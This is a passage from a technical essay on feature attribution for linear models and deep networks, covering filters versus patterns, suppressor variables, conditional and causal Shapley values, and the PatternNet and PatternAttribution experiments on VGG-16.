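| Assumed signal | Estimated signal | Attribution | Left over as distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | $(2.5, 2)$ | $(2.5, -2)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Along the filter | $(0.25, -0.25)$ | $(0.25, 0.25)$ | $(2.25, 2.25)$ |
| Along the pattern | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(2, 2)$ |

The true signal is $(0.5, 0)$ and the true distractor is $(2, 2)$, so only the pattern separates them correctly. But all three attributions add up to the output of 0.5, because their sum is $w \cdot \hat{s}$ and each estimate is built so that $w \cdot \hat{s} = w \cdot x$. Infinitely many other estimates also meet this condition, since any vector $u$ with $w \cdot u \neq 0$ can be rescaled until $w \cdot u$ equals the output. For instance, $u = (3, 2.5)$ gives the attribution $(3, -2.5)$, which also adds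 up to 0.5. Many attribution methods are designed so that their scores sum to the output, but in this example that property rules out none of the wrong answers.

The error in the first row comes from the distractor. The attribution $(2.5, -2)$ is the sum of the signal's contribution, $(0.5, 0)$, and the distractor's, $(2, -2)$. The distractor's contributions cancel when the model adds them up, but a heatmap displays them separately. If $e$ changes from 2 to $-2$ while $y$, and therefore the output, stays at 0.5, the attribution changes from $(2.5, -2)$ to $(-1.5, 2)$. Over the dataset, the second feature's attribution is $-e$, which has three times the variance of the output it is supposed to explain. Kindermans and colleagues blame these uncancelled contributions for the noisy look of LRP's heatmaps.

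The filter's attribution depends on $x$ only through the output, so it stays at $(0.25, 0.25)$ when $e$ changes. It is still wrong, because it always gives half the credit to a feature that contains no signal.

On a linear model, integrated gradients returns $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, which is $(2.5, -2)$ for a baseline of zero and $(0.5, 0)$, the same as the pattern, for the baseline $x' = (2, 2)$. The right baseline is therefore the distractor in the input at hand, and it has to change from one input to the next. Deep Taylor decomposition, a generalisation of LRP, measures contributions from a reference point at which the unit's output is zero, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that choosing this reference point amounts to estimating the distractor.

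Signal and attribution can also differ in sign. In the last row of the earlier table, where $a_s = (2, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$, the signal at $y = 0.5$ is $(1, 0.5)$ and the attribution is $(1, -0.5)$. The second entries have opposite signs because the second feature rises with the target but has a negative weight in the model.

### Scoring an estimate when the signal is unknown

In the toy example the true signal is there to compare with. For a trained network it is not, so Kindermans and colleagues needed a score that uses only the inputs, the outputs and the estimate. Their idea is to examine what the estimate leaves out. If $S(x)$ is the estimated signal, the remainder $x - S(x)$ should be pure distractor, and nobody should be able to predict the output from it. The quality of the estimate is

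$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \mathrm{corr}\big(w \cdot x,\; v \cdot (x - S(x))\big),$$

where $v$ is any set of weights on the remainder. Finding the best $v$ is an ordinary regression of the output on the remainder. A score of 1 means that no linear prediction works at all.

The filter's estimate leaves a remainder of $e + 0.5y$ in both entries. This remainder still contains half the signal, and its correlation with the output $y$ is $1/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.28$, so $\rho \approx 0.72$. The pattern's estimate leaves $(e, e)$, which is uncorrelated with $y$, so $\rho = 1$.

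The score depends on the strength of the distractor as well as the error in the estimate. If the standard deviation of $e$ is 10 instead of 1, the error in the filter's estimate stays the same, but the score rises to 0.97 because the distractor is much larger than the signal left in the remainder. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06. The measure can therefore rank two estimates for the same unit, but a score near 1 is weak evidence that an estimate is close to the true signal.

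The measure also has more than one optimum. Averaging the whole input and the pattern's estimate gives another estimate, $(1.5, 1)$ at the example point, which leaves half the true distractor as the remainder. Halving a quantity does not change its correlations, so this estimate also scores 1. Its attribution, $(1.5, -1)$, also adds up to 0.5. Using the whole input as the estimate leaves no remainder, so the correlation is undefined, and Kindermans and colleagues do not include this case when they compare estimates by this measure.

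They acknowledge that their covariance condition has several solutions. The only solution is $(0.5, 0)$ if we also assume that the signal is a fixed direction multiplied by the output. This assumption is reasonable for a linear unit. For units followed by a ReLU, they replace the fixed direction with two directions, one for positive outputs and one for negative outputs.

### Noise without structure

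The filter and pattern differ because the distractor affects several features together, which lets the model use one feature to correct another. If there were no distractor and each feature had independent noise with the same variance $\tau^2$, no feature would contain information about the noise in another, and the model could reduce the noise only by averaging.

If the signal direction is $a_s = (2, 1)$, any filter with $w \cdot a_s = 1$ preserves the signal, and the noise in its output has variance $\tau^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. This variance is $2\tau^2$ for $w = (1, -1)$ but only $0.2\tau^2$ for $w = (0.4, 0.2)$. The best filter is the shortest one that preserves the signal, and the shortest vector with $w \cdot a_s = 1$ points along $a_s$. The filter is then proportional to the pattern, so reading the weights as an explanation gives the right answer.

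Real data usually contain both kinds of noise. If every feature in the toy example also has independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, the least-squares filter is proportional to $(1 + \tau^2, -1)$. Its direction is $(1, -1)$ without that noise, as before, and $(2, -1)$ at $\tau^2 = 1$, and it approaches the pattern's direction, $(1, 0)$, as $\tau^2$ grows. Subtracting the second feature removes the distractor but adds that feature's own noise, so the subtraction helps less as $\tau^2$ increases.

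Filter and pattern also coincide when the distractor is perpendicular to the signal, as in the fourth row of the earlier table. The exact condition is that $\Sigma_x w$ be a multiple of $w$. Haufe and colleagues state a different condition, that weights are proportional to patterns only if the features are uncorrelated. This isn't necessary, since in the example with signal direction $(2, 1)$ the features are correlated through the signal they share. It also isn't sufficient, because uncorrelated features with unequal variances can still have weights and pattern entries in different proportions.

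### Conditions on the analysis

The derivation assumes that the signal enters the data linearly and is uncorrelated with the distractor. If one feature records $y^2$ and $y is spread evenly around zero, the covariance between them is zero, so the pattern's entry for that feature is zero even though $y$ determines it completely. If $y$ and $e$ have a covariance of 0.1, the filter $(1, -1)$ still recovers $y$ exactly, but the pattern becomes $(1.3, 0.3)$. Haufe and colleagues do not count this as an error, because the second feature is now statistically related to the target, but it means that a pattern cannot separate a process from others that tend to occur with it.

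Kindermans and colleagues also assume that the filter has learned to extract $y$ well. If training stopped early at $w = (1, -0.5)$, the output would be $y + 0.5e$, which has a correlation of 0.76 with the target, and the formula would give the pattern $(1.43, 0.86)$. The pattern's second entry is large because the output still contains some of the distractor. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a model predicts before interpreting its pattern.

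Computing the pattern from the true target instead of the model's output would restore $(1, 0)$. But Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, object that this would explain the task and not the model. The poorly trained model does respond to $e$, and $(1.43, 0.86)$ correctly describes how the inputs vary with its output. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that even a pattern computed from the output can include features to which the model gives no weight. The pattern is therefore open to dispute as a standard for explaining a model.

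Finally, the covariances must be estimated from limited data. With $n$ inputs from the toy example, the estimate of the pattern's second entry, which should be zero, has a standard error of about $1.73/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.17 for 100 inputs and 0.017 for 10,000. This error is proportional to the distractor's strength, so a distractor ten times as strong would raise it to 1.7 for 100 inputs, more than the true value of the first entry.

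*Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) measured this problem in models that predict people's test scores from the connections between brain regions. The study estimated patterns on separate halves of the data and compared them using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement. With 2,600 participants, the coefficient averaged 0.75 for cognitive scores, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The raw weights were unreliable even at that sample size. Patterns were more reliable for scores that the models predicted more accurately.

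## What counts as a correct explanation of a linear model

The argument for the linear test assumes that a linear model has a correct explanation and that we can derive it. Kindermans and colleagues derived theirs from the pattern, but other researchers have studied the same models and reached different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is too pessimistic if each attribution answers a definite question. A linear model is simple enough for us to list the questions and work out the answers.

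### Six questions about one model

Wilming and colleagues based their 2023 analysis on a problem with two features:

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The target $y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian and independent of $y$. In one of their settings, the noise terms have variances 0.8 and 0.5 and correlation 0.8. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, $y$ is whether a patient has a certain disease, $x_1$ is the patient's blood pressure, which the disease raises, and $x_2$ is the patient's age, which affects blood pressure but not the risk of the disease. Both features are measured relative to their averages, in arbitrary units.

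The best classifier is linear. With the weights scaled to length 1, its output is

$$f(x) = 0.70\,x_1 - 0.71\,x_2 \approx 0.70\,(x_1 - 1.01\,x_2),$$

and it diagnoses the disease when the output is positive. The number 1.01 is the slope of the regression line that predicts blood pressure from age, so the model subtracts the part of each reading that age accounts for. This reduces its error rate from 13% with blood pressure alone to 3%. Age gets the larger weight, although someone who knew only a patient's age could do no better than guess.

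Now take a patient with $x = (2, 1)$, for whom the output is 0.69. There are at least six candidates for the correct explanation:

| Candidate | Question it answers | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | How much does the output change if we raise this input by 1 and keep the other fixed? | 0.70 | $-0.71$ |
| Weight times input | How much does this term add to the output? | 1.41 | $-0.71$ |
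| Weight times deviation from the mean | How much does this term move the output away from its average? | 1.41 | $-0.71$ |
| Pattern | How much higher is this feature, on average, when the output is higher by 1? | 1.42 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | How much does learning this feature change the output we expect? | 0.82 | $-0.13$ |
| Causal effect on the target | How much would the disease change if we changed this feature? | 0 | 0 |

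The second and third candidates agree only because both averages are zero. The last row is zero because blood pressure is an effect of the disease in this example. A drug that lowered blood pressure would lower the model's output but would not cure the disease.

For the conditional Shapley values, we start with the expected output before we know anything about the patient, which is 0. Learning the age leaves it at 0, because older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, which raises the expected output by as much as the model subtracts for age. Learning only the blood pressure raises the expected output to 0.95, and learning both gives 0.69. Age therefore changes the expected output by 0 if we learn it first and by $-0.26$ if we learn it second, which averages to $-0.13$. A patient of average age with high blood pressure, $x = (2, 0)$, gets 0.23 for age, because knowing the age rules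 out old age as the reason for the high blood pressure.

### Suppressor variables

Age in this example is a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the target but improves prediction by helping to cancel noise in another feature. The term comes from older work in statistics and psychology. Martin and Haufe (2026) write in *cc-Shapley* that the definitions in that work partly contradict each other, and they define suppressors by their place in a causal graph. In the example, blood pressure is a collider, a variable with two causes, and age is a suppressor because it is connected to the disease through this collider. Their definition also includes features that themselves carry some information about the target.

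A suppressor is easy to confuse with a confounder, which influences both another feature and the target. A watermark on photographs can play either role. If it appears mostly on pictures of horses, a model can use it as a shortcut for recognising horses, and will fail on pictures without it. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a watermark unrelated to the class may overlap the object, in which case the best model uses the watermark to remove its effect on the object's appearance. A heatmap may highlight the watermark in both cases, but only the first model needs fixing.

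Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what common explanation methods return on the two-feature problem. Their formulas give the following values for the blood pressure model:

| Method | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Partial dependence plot (slope) | 0.70 | $-0.71$ |
| Marginal plot (height at $x_1 = 2$ and at $x_2 = 1$) | 0.95 | 0 |
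| Feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) | 0.68 | 0 |

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the squared error rises. Pixel flipping, in the simplified form that Wilming and colleagues analyse, removes a feature by setting its weight to zero. Both methods give age a positive score because the model predicts worse without age. LIME's coefficients are proportional to the weights, so LIME ranks age slightly above blood pressure. Both versions of SHAP also give age a nonzero score. The marginal version treats known and missing features as unrelated and returns the weight times the feature's deviation from its mean. The conditional version returns the conditional Shapley values.

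A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. For the patient at $(2, 1)$, the nearest point on the decision boundary is about $(1.51, 1.49)$, so the explanation is that the patient would have been on the borderline with lower blood pressure and a higher age. (The formula printed in the paper gives a point that is not on the boundary, but it also changes both features.)

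The two kinds of plot show why some methods give age a score of zero. A partial dependence plot sets every patient's age to the same value, leaves their blood pressures as they were, and averages the output. At $x_2 = 1$ the average is $-0.71$. A marginal plot averages the output only over patients of that age. At $x_2 = 1$ their blood pressure is 1.01 above average, which adds 0.71 and cancels the effect of age, so the plot is flat at zero. Zien and colleagues' measure, FIRM, is zero whenever the marginal plot is flat, and the pattern's entry for age is also zero.

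Wilming and colleagues attribute these zeros to the methods' use of correlations in the data. That can't fully explain them, because conditional SHAP uses the same correlations and still gives age a score. The marginal plot, FIRM and the pattern each relate the output to one feature at a time, whereas conditional SHAP also measures what age adds once the blood pressure is known. The same difference appears when the Shapley value divides up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. Age alone explains none of the variance, but adding it to blood pressure raises $R^2$ from 0.56 to 0.78, so age gets half the gain, 0.11. Wilming and colleagues get zero for age only with an approximation that keeps the full model's weights instead of refitting the model for each set of features.

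Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training the model. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this in the same kind of two-feature problem. Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, and the result depends on which combinations we choose. The symmetric choice, which keeps each new feature as close as possible to an old one, gives weights of 0.74 and $-0.29$ in the blood pressure example, so age still gets a nonzero weight. If we instead keep age and replace blood pressure with the part of it that age doesn't predict, the weight on age is exactly zero. But this only moves the adjustment for age from the model into the definition of the first feature.

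### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues began their 2021 benchmark study by asking what the correct heatmap would be for a given model and dataset. They found this too hard to define, so they settled for a necessary condition. Haufe and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call it the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the target:

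$$\text{feature } j \text{ is marked important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are not independent.}$$

The implication holds in only one direction, so a method that never marks anything as important still has the property. The property also doesn't determine how large any score should be.

Haufe and colleagues argue that explanations need this property to serve the purposes people use them for. One purpose is checking a model against expert knowledge. A doctor who knows that a disease is equally common at all ages may reject a model after seeing that its diagnosis depended heavily on age, even though it makes a quarter as many errors as the model without age. Another is scientific discovery, where a researcher may take a highlighted feature for a correlate or cause of the disease. The third is finding something to change to improve the outcome, but changing a suppressor does not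 affect the target.

Their argument matters especially for protected attributes. An auditor might find that the blood pressure model gives its largest weight to age and order the hospital to remove age from the model. The original model's output is statistically independent of age, so old and young patients have the same distribution of scores. Without age, the model would score older patients higher, although they are no more likely to be ill. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model may give weight to a protected attribute only to make its output independent of that attribute.

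But the property is necessary for only some of the things people want from explanations. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so they can drop the rest. An explanation that gave age zero importance would mislead this developer, because the model does use age.

Some statisticians start from a condition that contradicts the association property. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that a feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the target once all the other features are known. Age is independent of the disease overall, but among patients with the same blood pressure, younger patients are more likely to be ill. Age must therefore have nonzero importance under their axiom but zero importance under the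 association property.

The two conditions also differ on features that duplicate information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulate a target that depends on one feature alone, and include a second feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. Shapley values give the second feature some importance. The association property allows this because the second feature is associated with the target, but the axiom rules it out because the second feature adds nothing once the first is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that such scores lead to false discoveries, and Haufe and colleagues say the same about scores for suppressors. But Haufe and colleagues count any feature associated with the target as a discovery, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues count only features with information that no other feature provides.

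A further axiom, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues report but do not adopt, nearly makes the weights correct by definition. It requires each feature's importance to equal its squared weight when the best predictor is linear. For the blood pressure model, that makes age (0.51) slightly more important than blood pressure (0.49).

### True to the model or true to the data

Users of SHAP have had a similar dispute about how to treat a missing feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal SHAP with a simple example. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. The model ignores $x_2$, but for the input $(1, 1)$, conditional SHAP divides the difference between the output and its average, $1 - 0.5$, equally between the features. It therefore gives $x_2$ 0.25, while marginal SHAP gives it zero.

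Their causal argument is about what causes the model's output, not what causes the disease. They distinguish a feature of the patient from the number that someone enters into the program. We can change the number for age and leave the number for blood pressure alone, even though blood pressure tends to change as real patients age. The effect of such a change is an average over the usual values of the other inputs, and marginal SHAP uses this average.

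Changing the number entered for a feature and changing the feature itself can have different effects on the output. In the earlier example with $x_1 = y - x_2$, the model computes $x_1 + x_2$. If we increase only the number entered for $x_2$ by 1, the output rises by 1, but if $x_2$ itself increases by 1, $x_1$ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use this example to question what it means for a model to use a feature.

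In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the application, since marginal SHAP is true to the model and conditional SHAP to the data. They support their argument with two experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending website to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal SHAP. This was almost guaranteed, because replacing feature $j$ with its average in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by exactly $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, which is the marginal Shapley value, so no other order could have done better. The experiment also measures only the risk that the model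 predicts. An applicant who follows the advice may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

The second experiment is better evidence because the right answer did not come from either formula. Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, chose 40 of the genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and often picks only some of the genes in a correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at each position in the ranking, because it also gives credit to genes the lasso left out. When they used the elastic net, a training method that spreads the weights over correlated genes, marginal SHAP could spread the credit too, so part of the problem was the model rather than the explanation.

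Conditional SHAP can even give importance to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it importance because it was correlated with the other features. They think this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also do this.

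Their two categories leave out the pattern. Conditional SHAP is their example of a method that is true to the data, yet it gives age a score of $-0.13$, so it lacks the association property. Their gene experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because the simulated genes cause the drug response, whereas in the examples above, a feature is a suppressor because it and the target both affect another feature.

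Other researchers treat the model-based answer as obvious. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) states without argument that the relevance of a linear model's inputs can be calculated directly as the weight times the input. LRP's basic rule is exactly right for a linear model by this standard but wrong by that of Kindermans and colleagues, even though the two papers agree on every number the rule returns.

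The objection from Günther and colleagues, that explanations which depend only on the data are trivial, doesn't apply to a pattern computed from the model's output. Anyone who knows the covariances of the features can convert that pattern back into the weights, so for them the two contain the same information about a linear model. People who look at a heatmap usually don't know the covariances and can't convert one into the other, so they need to be told whether the heatmap shows the weights or the pattern.

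### Causal context

Martin and Haufe accept that suppressors should get no importance but argue that relating features to the target one at a time isn't enough. A target can depend on two features jointly and on neither alone, as when it is the product of two independent coin flips that each count as $-1$ or $1$. A method therefore has to consider each feature in the context of the others, but doing so gives suppressors importance again.

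Their main example is a blood test for diabetes. A patient has eaten breakfast before the test, against the doctor's instructions, and the measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the glucose is 125. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the chance of diabetes is about 96%. If the patient ate 60 units, it is about 3%, because the breakfast explains the reading. Conventional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrate a negative score, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

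Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), replaces observed context with intervention. It measures how informative carbohydrate would be about diabetes if someone had set the patients' glucose to 125, rather than among patients whose glucose happens to be 125. Glucose set this way no longer depends on the breakfast or the disease, so carbohydrate provides no information about diabetes and gets a score of zero. Glucose still gets credit in the context of a known breakfast, where it is more informative than on its own, so the benefit of knowing about the breakfast counts towards the importance of glucose.

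They also tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each, comparing a feature's regression coefficient on its own with its coefficient in the context of a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider between the first feature and the target, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but intervening on it left the coefficient the same.

Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives no importance to a feature that has no open path to the target in the causal graph. This matches the association property only if every open path produces an association. In the coin-flip example, both features have open paths to the target but neither is associated with it on its own, and cc-Shapley still gives both importance.

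The same thing can happen in purely linear data. Suppose doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients. Let health $h$ have variance 4, and let the dose be $d = -h/4 + u$, where $u$ is independent of $h$ and has variance $3/4$. Recovery is $y = d + h$, so the drug works: each extra unit of the dose adds one unit of recovery. But

$$\mathrm{cov}[d, y] = \mathrm{var}(d) + \mathrm{cov}[d, h] = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

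because the sickest patients get the most of the drug. If the variables are Gaussian, dose and recovery are independent, so the association property forbids giving any importance to the dose, and the pattern's entry for it is zero. The weight is 1, which is the true effect. cc-Shapley also gives the dose credit, equal to half the amount by which it exceeds the usual dose for a patient in that state of health. For someone looking for a treatment, the association property is therefore not a necessary condition, although treatment is one of the purposes for which Haufe and colleagues say it is.

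Exact cancellation like this is a coincidence, and many researchers in causal inference assume it doesn't occur. But near-cancellation is enough to make a useful treatment look unimportant, and it can arise when doctors treat the sickest patients most, which is common.

The main difficulty with cc-Shapley is that it needs the causal graph, which usually can't be worked out from the data alone. It also has to fit two models for every feature in every context, and with eight features there are 128 contexts for each. Martin and Haufe add that a causal graph assumes each variable has a fixed meaning, which isn't true of a pixel. Günther and colleagues would object more basically that cc-Shapley fits new models to estimate how the features relate to the target, and doesn't use the model we wanted to explain.

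### Which verdicts depend on the standard

Four kinds of feature are enough to separate the standards. The table shows whether each standard gives a feature any importance, assuming that the model is the best linear predictor:

| Standard | Suppressor (age) | Correlated with a used feature, but unused | Effective drug with no association | Unused and unrelated to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
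| Weight or contribution | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pattern | no | yes | no | no |
| Conditional Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | no |
| cc-Shapley | no | yes | yes | no |
| Causal effect on the target | no | no | yes | no |

No two rows are the same, and the standards all agree only on the last feature, which has no weight and no relation to anything else. A method that gives importance to such a feature is therefore wrong by every standard. This check is modest, but it can be applied without settling what importance means.

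Whichever standard is used, a method fails if it gives different explanations for the same linear function on the same data. Guided Backprop does this when the function is rewritten with two ReLUs. All five standards depend only on the function, the input and the process that generated the data, so at least one of the two explanations is wrong.

The other error is to return numbers that answer none of the questions. The rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the patient at $(2, 1)$ scores of 0.46 for blood pressure and 0.23 for age. Age gets a positive score even though it lowers this patient's output and is neither associated with the disease nor a cause of it. Anyone defending the rule would have to specify another question that these numbers answer.

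The best-known results of the linear test depend on the standard for a correct explanation. The gradient, LRP's basic rule, integrated gradients and marginal SHAP are wrong if a correct explanation must leave out suppressors, and right if it must describe how the model computes its output. The opposite holds for PatternNet. The second premise of the argument should therefore be narrowed to the claim that we can derive the correct explanation of a linear model for a stated question. With this premise, the test can still refute a method offered as an answer to that question. For example, the gradient fails to show which measurements are related to the disease, and the pattern fails to show which measurements the hospital can stop collecting. The pattern's entry for age is zero, but the error rate would rise from 3% to 13% without age.

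## From one linear unit to a deep network

Kindermans and colleagues built two methods for deep networks by explaining each unit as a linear model and passing the results back layer by layer, as LRP does. Such methods succeed only if the explanations of the units combine into a correct explanation of the network. We can calculate whether they do for two linear layers, and there are experiments on deeper networks.

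### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) developed the theory behind layer-by-layer explanation in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A deep network is too complicated to decompose all at once, so they decompose each unit separately and pass the results back from the output to the pixels.

To decompose a single unit, they choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which the unit's output is just zero, and give feature $j$ the attribution $w_j(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)$. These attributions add up to the output for every root point. The unit with weights $(3, -2)$ has output 4 at the input $(2, 1)$, and its root points form the line $3x_1 = 2x_2$. Some choices on this line are:

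| Choice of root point | Root point | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (LRP's basic rule) | $(0, 0)$ | $(6, -2)$ |
| Nearest root ($w^2$-rule) | $(1.08, 1.62)$ | $(2.77, 1.23)$ |
| Shrink only the inputs with positive weights ($z^+$-rule) | $(0.67, 1)$ | $(4, 0)$ |
| Remove the signal estimated from the pattern | $(0.86, 1.29)$ | $(3.43, 0.57)$ |

The last row assumes features with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Because the unit is linear, all four decompositions are exact, and Taylor's theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

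Montavon and colleagues say that the scores should add up to the output and that none should be negative. They show that if every layer's decomposition has these two properties, so does the heatmap for the whole network. But they also point out that dividing the output equally among all the pixels satisfies both conditions, so the properties that carry over from the layers to the network don't rule out a uniform heatmap.

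The $z^+$-rule also shows that one success on a linear model can be weak evidence for an explanation method. In the toy example with filter $(1, -1)$ and input $(2.5, 2)$, the rule returns $(0.5, 0)$, the attribution that Kindermans and colleagues consider correct. This happens because the rule ignores negative weights, and the feature without signal happens to have one. If the distractor's direction is $(-1, 1)$ instead, both weights are positive. With $y = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$, the input is $(0.3, 0.2)$, and the rule returns $(0.3, 0.2)$ rather than $(0.5, 0)$.

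### How PatternNet and PatternAttribution work

PatternNet and PatternAttribution choose the root point from data. They run training images through the network and record each unit's inputs $x$ and its output $y = w \cdot x$ before the ReLU. They then estimate the unit's pattern from these records.

Kindermans and colleagues use two patterns per unit, one for inputs that make the unit active ($y > 0$) and one for the rest. A ReLU discards negative outputs, so the unit only has to filter out the distractor on active inputs, and the signal and distractor may differ on other inputs. Suppose the filter is $(1, -1)$, and the input is $y\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1)$ when $y$ is positive but $y\,(2, 1) + e\,(1, 1)$ when $y$ is negative. If $y$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and $e$ averages zero, a single pattern fitted to all inputs is $(1.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the two signal directions. It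 gives the second feature credit on active inputs, where that feature contains only the distractor.

The pattern for the active regime is

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w \cdot \big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)},$$

where $E_+$ averages only over inputs that make the unit active. In the example this gives $(1, 0)$, and the matching formula for inactive inputs gives $(2, 1)$.

Kindermans and colleagues state that this estimator reduces to the ordinary pattern when input and output are linearly related. As printed, the formula guarantees this only if the features average zero. If $e$ averages 1 in the original toy example, the signal direction is still $(1, 0)$, but $E_+[xy] = (5/6, 1/2)$ and $E[y] = 0$, so $a_+ = (2.5, 1.5)$. Sixt and colleagues write the formula with $E_+[y]$ instead of $E[y]$, which gives $(1, 0)$. The discrepancy could matter in deep networks because most units receive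 the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative and so have positive averages.

The second stage is a backward pass like the one that computes a gradient, starting at the output we want to explain. Each active unit multiplies what it receives by its weights and passes the products to its inputs, while inactive units pass on nothing. PatternNet replaces the weights $w$ with the pattern $a_+$, which gives an estimate of the signal that we can view as an image. PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the product of the weight and the corresponding entry of $a_+$, which gives a heatmap of contributions. The inactive pattern is needed only to score the signal estimates.

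### Two linear layers

Both methods give the right answer for a single linear layer with centred features. We can test whether they still do so for two layers by splitting the toy model $x_1 - x_2$ into steps. The first layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the second computes $h_1 - 2h_2$. The function is unchanged, so the correct pattern is still $(1, 0)$.

Since $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$, the hidden units are $h_1 = y + 2e$ and $h_2 = e$. Only $h_1$ contains signal, so the second layer's pattern is $(1, 0)$ and the backward pass assigns all credit to $h_1$. But $h_1$ consists mostly of distractor. With the variances used earlier ($1/3$ for $y$ and 1 for $e$), the pattern for $h_1$ is $(7/13, 6/13)$, so PatternNet returns $(0.54, 0.46)$ and gives almost half the credit to $x_2$, which contains no signal. PatternAttribution returns the same numbers because the weights along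 this path are all 1.

On the forward pass, the second layer removes the distractor from $h_1$ by subtracting $2h_2$. The backward pass has no matching step, because the pattern's entry for $h_2$ is zero. Patterns combine correctly when the hidden units are uncorrelated, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

Weights do not have this problem. Multiplying them through the two layers gives $(1, 1) - 2\,(0, 1) = (1, -1)$, the filter of the original model. LRP's basic rule also gives the same result with one layer or two, $(2.5, -2)$ at the input $(2.5, 2)$. So splitting a linear model into layers can change the answers of the methods that Kindermans and colleagues propose, but not of the methods they reject. The later method PatternLocal avoids the problem by finding the local weights of the whole network first and then converting them into a pattern once.

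A test that used only one-layer linear models would miss this fault, but also testing each model split into several linear layers would reveal it without any nonlinear network.

### The experiments on VGG-16

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on VGG-16, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 13 convolutional layers, where each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, followed by three dense layers, where each unit takes input from the whole layer below. The team estimated the patterns from half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

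In the first experiment, they scored signal estimates for individual units with their measure $\rho$, which is high when a unit's output cannot be predicted from what the estimate leaves out. They fitted these predictions on the other half of the training images and scored them on the 50,000 validation images. Estimates along the filter removed some information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The linear and two-regime patterns both did much better throughout. They were about equal in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-regime pattern was better in the dense layers.

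This is good evidence that filters and patterns differ inside a real network. It is less convincing as a comparison of estimates, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by optimising the measure they then used for scoring. Testing on new images guards against overfitting but does not correct for a measure that favours one of the estimates. The measure also evaluates each unit separately, so it could not have revealed the problem with two layers.

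The second experiment tested whole heatmaps. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the attribution within each patch, and replaced up to 100 patches with their average colour, starting with the highest. That covers about 16% of the image. The faster the network's confidence in its original answer falls, the better the heatmap has found what the network relies on. The results, from best to worst, were:

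| Estimate of the signal | Right for a linear model, by the pattern standard? |
|---|---|
| Two-regime pattern | yes, for centred features |
| Whole input (LRP's basic rule) | no |
| Along the filter | no |
| Linear pattern | yes |
| Patches in random order | not applicable |

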